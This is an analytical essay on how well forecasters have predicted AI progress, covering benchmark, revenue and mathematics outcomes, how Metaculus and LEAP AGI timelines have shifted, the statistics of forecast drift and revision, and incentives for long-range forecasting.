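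The 2035 median is not directly comparable with the others. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude, so his proof may never count, and a journal could take years to publish any of the 2026 results. Only 17 people had forecast the question by June 2026. Its median date was four months later than in August 2025, though models had improved greatly in between, which suggests that few of the forecasters were updating.

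Even people close to the subject expected the Millennium problems to last longer. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Shortly before the Navier–Stokes proof, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* said the remaining Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans. It also reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought more computing power could change this.

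### Does everyone underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that almost everyone has underestimated how fast AI would progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest off. Sorting the results by subject shows where this is true.

| Subject | Forecasts too low | Forecasts about right | Forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and mathematics | All four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament; Cybench and OSWorld in the 2025 survey; FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro in LEAP; Millennium problems | RE-Bench and FrontierMath in the 2025 survey; time horizons in *AI 2027*'s corrected path | SWE-bench Verified in the 2025 survey and *AI 2027* |
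| Revenue | 2025 survey; LEAP | OpenAI's 2025 revenue in *AI 2027* | None yet |
| Adoption | Level of AI use at work in LEAP | | Growth in AI use at work in LEAP |
| Risk and social effects | OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | No large effect on GDP or employment so far | Public concern |

The evidence for underestimation is strong for revenue, fairly strong for benchmarks and much weaker for effects on society. Todd points out that most forecasters, including him, expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared. They deserve only a little credit for this, because forecasts that a slow-moving quantity will barely change are usually right, as the no-change algorithm showed in the 2022 tournament.

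Epoch AI thinks respondents to the 2025 survey predicted real-world effects less accurately partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. Revenue and public concern also depend on how people react to AI, which benchmark scores don't measure. Someone who knew in advance that scores on FrontierMath would reach 40% in 2025 would still have had little idea whether AI companies would earn $15 billion or $30 billion.

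Famous predictions have often overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 prominent public predictions in September, five of which had been settled. Only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The site is anonymous and deliberately picks high-profile predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't representative. It is also hard to say when an AI agent has "joined the workforce". But these predictions show that "everyone" is an exaggeration. Todd makes a similar exception for the leaders of AI companies. He thinks their forecasts for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months.

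The direction of the errors has also changed over time. On Metaculus's AI questions, forecasters had a weak tendency to overestimate progress in the 2021 analysis, while *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) found errors in both directions. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 AI scientists from about six years before ChatGPT's release and judged their forecasts for 32 milestones "just right" overall.

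### Which questions have resolved, and who answered them

Early resolution biases these results too. The Olympiad question counts towards the 2022 tournament's average only because AI won gold in 2025, and few people would be checking the researchers' forecasts about the Millennium problems today if AI hadn't solved one.

Leaving out the Olympiad raises the average probability in the 2022 tournament from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters and from 24.6% to 30% for experts. If three forecasts are unbiased and their outcomes are independent, an average of 12.2% or lower would occur less than 1% of the time, and an average of 30% or lower about 12% of the time. The superforecasters therefore almost certainly underestimated progress on these benchmarks, while the experts' result could more easily be bad luck.

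Accuracy also depended on who was forecasting. In the winter of 2024–25, respondents to AI Digest's survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. At least seven months later, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 as a member of the LEAP panel, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The survey's self-selected enthusiasts were right about this benchmark, while the panel's experts, whom policymakers would be more likely to consult, gave forecasts that were far too low. A claim about "forecasters" based on only one of these groups would be misleading.

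The enthusiasts' interest in AI may also explain some of their errors, since people who spend much of their time thinking about AI may overestimate how soon others will start worrying about it. But this can't explain their revenue forecast, which was much too low even though they were inclined to expect a lot from AI.

### How many separate surprises there were

The long list of forecasts that were too low makes a bias look more certain than it is, because many of them failed for the same reason. If n outcomes each have a correlation of ρ with every other outcome, their average error is about as informative as that of

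n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent outcomes. Ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth only about 1.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth 3.6.

These outcomes are probably highly correlated, though nobody has measured the correlation. Better reasoning models contributed to the Olympiad gold, the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro scores, the longer time horizons and the proofs of 2026. The earlier benchmark results in the 2022 tournament reflect the general improvement of language models after ChatGPT. Revenue was a third surprise, but not a fully separate one, because better models attracted customers. By September 2025, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had more than $500 million in annualized revenue, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

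On this count there have been about three surprises, and in each one progress was faster than forecast. If forecasters were unbiased and the surprises were independent, all three would fall in the same direction a quarter of the time. The pattern is therefore some evidence of bias, but much weaker evidence than a dozen separate misses would be. The size of the misses strengthens it, because a forecast that is too low by a factor of two is harder to explain by chance than one that is too low by 5%.

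Forecasters' answers are also correlated. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave a high answer to one question in the 2025 survey tended to give high answers to most of the others. The same optimists will therefore rank near the top on many questions when progress is faster than expected, and would drop on many when it is slow, so their success in a fast year is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

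Forecasters who accept that they have a bias still have to decide how much to correct for it. After o3's FrontierMath score became public, respondents' forecasts went from about 30 points too low to about 10 points too high. Many expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep rising rapidly until they reached the ceiling, but they didn't. Todd decided that his early forecasts were too cautious and predicted that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by October he thought this might be too high.

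Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also suggest that the same correction would not suit every kind of task. She gave AI about an 80% chance of learning to play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she noted that Anthropic's Fable had beaten Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours, not far from what a child might need. But she gave AI only about a 20% chance of being able to write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, and the proofs of 2026 suggest that this was much too low. Raising all her probabilities by the same amount would have improved the mathematics forecast, but it would also have raised the 20% chance she gave AI of organizing a wedding for 100 guests, and the proofs are little evidence that AI could do that.

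## Forecasting the date of general AI

Nobody can yet score a forecast that general AI will arrive in 2033, but readers can check how it has changed, whether it is consistent with the same people's other forecasts, and what happened to the milestones that should come first. In 2020, Metaculus opened its two questions about when general AI will arrive, so they have a long public record.

A median date of April 2030 means the crowd sees a 50% chance of general AI by then and a 50% chance that it comes later or never.

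### How the Metaculus dates have moved

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that passes four tests, including playing an old Atari game. The question about "general" AI has harder tests and adds robotics.

In 2020, the median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported that forecasters expected AGI around 2035 to 2040, though this may refer to the easier question, since people have used "AGI" for both questions. By December 2024, forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that all had shortened their estimates, but none seemed especially reliable.

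Since early 2025 the dates have moved in both directions.

| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 4, 2030 |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2, 2027 | – |
| September 5, 2025 | April 16, 2027 | – |
| October 13, 2025 | August 15, 2027 | October 2033 |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 26, 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
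| October 2026 (possibly July) | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| After November 10, 2026 | – | April 15, 2030 |

The Metaculus figures in the second-to-last row are dated October 26 in one copy and July 26 elsewhere. July fits slightly better, because forecasters gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by September 23, 2026, a date that had already passed by late October.

Parts of these forecasts can now be checked. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by December 28, 2025. It did not arrive by then, which is consistent with a well-calibrated forecast, since events given a 25% chance should fail to happen about three times in four. The February 2025 median on Metaculus was 2026. If the question is still open after 2026, that median will have been too early, as well-calibrated medians are about half the time. These are not two independent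 tests, because both depend on the same event.

A few dozen active users may be able to shift Metaculus's forecast dates for general AI. If Metaculus weights date forecasts by recency, as it does yes/no forecasts, the newest 57 or so of 1,800 forecasts carry half the total weight.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters on its LEAP panel, in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, to predict AI's effect on society by 2040. They used a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average prediction rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Across both groups, 15% of people raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and the remaining 74% changed it by one level or less.

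### Why a date moves later when nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster is sure that general AI will arrive between 2027 and 2036 and gives each of those ten years a 10% chance. Her median is the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without general AI, each of the nine remaining years has a chance of about 11%, and her median becomes the middle of 2032. Her median is now six months later, although she has learned only that general AI didn't arrive in 2027.

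Her probability of general AI by the end of 2031 has also fallen, from 50% to 44%. At the start of 2027 she could see that this fall was likely, but she could also see a 10% chance that general AI would arrive that year and take the probability to 100%. The two possibilities average out to her original forecast:

0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 44.4% = 50%.

A well-formed forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, so a forecaster who expects, on average, to say 60% next year should say 60% now. This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not to a median date, which usually moves later and occasionally jumps to the present because the event has happened.

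The same calculation works for the real forecasts. On September 5, 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by January 10, 2026, 50% by April 16, 2027 and 75% by May 19, 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 34% of it fell before June 20, 2026. The median of the rest was in May 2029, 25 months later than the original median. The actual Metaculus median on June 20 was June 2028, only 14 months later than the original, so it would probably have been wrong to conclude from the later date that forecasters had lost confidence in AI.

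Inattention could explain part of the difference, because the crowd's predicted date stays too early when forecasters don't return to update it. Metaculus lets a forecast stand for 10% of a question's lifetime, or 18 years for this question.

In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was April 4, 2030, with a 25–75% range from October 2026 to April 2038. The most recent median is April 15, 2030, only 11 days later. But if the February 2025 forecast were adjusted only for the time that has passed without general AI, its median would now be around the middle of 2034. Forecasters now expect general AI about four years sooner than their earlier forecast implied.

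### When a revision is evidence of a mistake

An analyst can test for drift by tracking the probability that general AI arrives by a fixed date, such as the end of 2035, and checking whether the changes tend to go one way. The medians in the table allow only a rough version of this test. From October 2025, the median date for general AI moved earlier five times in a row. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of drift, because the first three moves were only two to four months each and the copies are unevenly spaced.

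The long shift in the forecast date since 2020 looks more like drift, but a single question isn't enough to show that it is. If general AI arrives in 2030, any sound series of forecasts for "by 2035" will have risen to 100%. A fair test needs many questions, including some about events that never happened.

Large revisions are less suspicious than they seem. For a sound forecast that starts at probability p, the squared changes up to the final outcome should add up, on average, to

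p(1 − p).

If a forecast starts at 50%, the squares of its later changes should add up to 0.25 on average. A single jump from 50% to 100% reaches that total, as do 25 changes of ten points each. A forecaster who moves from 30% to 70% and back has already reached 0.32. Doing this across many questions would suggest overreaction, but one or two big changes would not.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project brought forward its date for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months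 earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that outcome at under 4%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had previously given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

A good forecaster should revise after a surprise, so the surprise is better evidence of a mistake than the revision is. It prompted a search for flaws in the model. But a sound model should produce about one surprise of that size in every 25 independent predictions, and the project forecasts many quantities.

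Mowshowitz (2026) makes a more damaging criticism in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He argues that many people's revisions that month were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace and METR's findings should have surprised nobody. If he is right, those people could have predicted that they would change their minds. They can reply that they had reason not to fully trust the companies' descriptions of themselves until an outside body confirmed them. Their earlier predictions of what METR would find could settle this, but few had written them down.

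A revised forecast can also reflect both new evidence about AI and a changed view of what the milestone requires. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because he now thought it would require an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier, a third of the revision.

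### Why LEAP's date is so much later

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP's members forecast when AGI would exist. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor, and more than half of the panelists must agree that it exists.

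The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25–75% range of 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Soon afterwards, the Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033, 17 years before the experts' median date.

The condition makes this gap look smaller than it is. Multiplying by 80% gives approximate chances without it.

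| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. Metaculus's date has no such condition, so the like-for-like gap is nearly 25 years.

Different definitions can easily produce gaps of that size. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Adamczewski found that other writers quoted the earlier date far more often.

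Metaculus forecasts have a similar oddity, because they imply that superintelligent AI will arrive before general AI. In the copy from late October 2025, forecasters expected superintelligent AI 32.8 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI gives July 2030, almost three years before their date for general AI. Medians don't add exactly, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question. Still, the most likely explanation is that the general AI date partly reflects when people expect a robot to be able to assemble a model car. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier, but it covers every office job, which should make it later.

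Different definitions explain only some of the variation between forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. LEAP's experts gave a lower standard of ability only a 20% chance of being met by 2039. The METR report came out between the two forecasts and accounts for some of this gap. Some of the rest may come from LEAP's panelists expecting their colleagues to be slow to recognize AGI. But most of it is probably because people interpret similar evidence differently.

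People with short timelines may also be more willing to answer questions about AGI. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with strong track records, warned that members who see AI as important could have been more likely to join its exercise. In an earlier round, the group gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years, by late 2042. LEAP's experts gave about 27% for the same date more than three years later, after very fast progress in AI.

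Forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain why forecasts differ, because LEAP's superforecasters and experts nearly agree, with both groups at 40% or a little more for 2050. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, while experts gave 45.5%. If the questions are comparable, superforecasters have roughly doubled their estimate and experts have barely changed theirs. However, the wording differs, and at most 15 experts answered in 2022.

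A small Manifold market uses Metaculus's criteria but has a different crowd. In April 2026 its expected date was 2036, about three years after the Metaculus median. The Manifold figure is an average, which a few bets on distant dates can pull later, so the two crowds may have agreed more closely than the gap suggests. This rough agreement hints that the criteria matter a great deal, but the institute could test this directly by asking LEAP's panel the Metaculus question.

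### What a forecaster gains by being right

The question about general AI is due to close in December 2199. When a question resolves early, Metaculus usually scores the remaining time until the scheduled close as zero. If it does so here and general AI arrives in April 2030, about 95% of the question's lifetime will count as zero. A forecaster who had averaged 50 Peer points from the question's opening until then would receive about 2.7, and one who joined at the start of 2027 and averaged 50 from then on would receive about 0.9.

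Metaculus can also score forecasts as they stood at a single moment, which for this question is August 25, 2020, two days after the question opened. Forecasts entered since then would not count toward that score. People presumably forecast general AI out of interest or for their reputations. They lose almost nothing by being careless, or by entering an early date because they want governments to act.

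AI Impacts points out that real-money markets can't reward a correct prediction if the predicted event prevents the payout, and many people think human-level AI could cause human extinction. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and thinks that, if it comes, there is a 10% chance nobody will be around to collect. A contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2030 is worth only 45 cents to him, even before he considers the interest he gives up by waiting.

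Someone who bets that AI will end the world can't collect after winning, but an upfront loan lets them use the money before then. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. The lender has to trust the borrower to repay after 13 years, which would be hard to arrange for thousands of strangers.

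Other proposals replace the distant outcome with something nearer. Platforms can ask whether AGI will arrive by each yearly deadline, though the first few outcomes are little help in judging a forecaster whose median is 2050. They can also make the AGI forecast conditional on a nearer event. Fifteen Metaculus forecasters estimated that AGI would arrive in May 2030 if three AI labs constrained capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they didn't. The labs didn't, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. The second can't be resolved until AGI arrives, so forecasters must wait just as long for their reward as they would without the condition.

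Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters much sooner. The organizers split them into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone assumes that the others are honest and well informed, the best strategy is to work out the most reasonable forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute lists incentives for truthful long-run forecasts among the methods it has developed. But reciprocal scoring also rewards shared mistakes. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2030, but knows that the other group's median will be 2045, gets the highest reward by answering 2045.

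A platform could also reward people for predicting what its median forecast will be in two years. This would encourage them to correct any drift in the median that they can foresee, but it would still reward them for predicting opinion rather than progress in AI.

### Does accuracy on nearer questions carry over?

If forecasts of general AI are too long-range to reward for accuracy, a good record on shorter questions may not show readers whom to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-run risks such as human extinction. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

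The most and least accurate participants held similar long-run views, so picking out the accurate ones doesn't tell readers which view to believe. Nobody knows the right answers yet, so this doesn't show that accurate forecasters are bad at long-run forecasting. The test could also have missed a modest relationship between accuracy and long-run views. With 169 people, chance can produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and if luck caused half of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, and the long-run questions were about risks rather than dates.

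There is a good case that nearer milestones are informative anyway, whoever forecast them, because a model of AI progress that predicts a date for general AI also predicts what should happen on the way there. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its scenario from April of that year. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid 2029. By July 2026 the project's preliminary estimate of the pace was 75%, which would bring the range forward to August 2027 through December 2028. The project expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates later, before counting any help from AI itself. Todd also reports that his forecasts improved after early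 results exposed two errors in his method.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known forecasters earned their reputations when the future of AI depended mostly on technical progress. Her example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including one that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but its political and cultural predictions mostly did not. Nardo thinks the future of AI will increasingly depend on politics and the economy, where extrapolating trends works badly.

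Metaculus users seem to agree that politics could change the date of general AI. When voting on what could shift it, they gave 83 votes to a Chinese war with Taiwan and 50 to strong US regulation, compared with eight for published evidence of AI agents that reliably complete long chains of steps, according to Longterm Wiki's copy from February 2026.

Nardo's argument is stronger for dates in the 2040s than for a forecast of 2028, because the later dates leave more time for wars, laws and recessions. Nearer milestones should therefore be better evidence of whether the short-term forecasts are right than of whether a long-term one should be 2045 or 2060.

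### Questions that could separate the views

Several questions due by about 2030 bear on the disagreement.

| Question | Due | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be better than top experts at virtually all tasks? | End of 2027 | AI Futures Project authors 35–65% |
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's measure? | When it happens | LEAP superforecasters 2028, experts 2030 |
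| Will employment in US finance and professional services fall by more than 1% in a single month? | Before 2030 | Metaculus 6% (11 forecasters) |
| Will the two largest AI labs have annualized revenue above $1 trillion? | 2030 | Metaculus 70% (9 forecasters) |
| Will Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? | 2030 | Superforecasters 1%, AI experts 9% |
| What share of LEAP's panel will say that progress was "rapid"? | End of 2030 | LEAP experts 23% |

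The 2022 tournament also has questions resolving in 2030 on labor force participation in wealthy countries and on software's share of US GDP.

A question's outcome helps decide between two views only to the extent that they gave that outcome different probabilities. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the odds will shift ninefold towards the experts' view. If he doesn't, as both groups expect, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters' view by less than a tenth, because the two groups gave that outcome similar probabilities, 99% and 91%. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* does even less to distinguish between views. Traders gave it 3% in May 2026, a forecast that someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 could both accept.

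The revenue question is a limited guide to when general AI will arrive, because OpenAI and Anthropic could pass $1 trillion in annualized revenue by the end of 2030 without AI that can do every office job. They had about $100 billion by July 2026, so they would need to grow just under 70% a year, far slower than their recent growth. A sudden fall in office employment would be stronger evidence of general AI, although a recession could also cause one.

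The forecast for the end of 2027 is likely to be the most useful. Suppose one person gives general AI a 50% chance of existing by then, and another, whose views are closer to the LEAP median, gives it 2%. If it exists by then, the odds favoring the first person's view over the second's rise 25-fold. If it doesn't, those odds fall by about half. The two would first have to agree on how to recognize such AI, since no tracker measures it.
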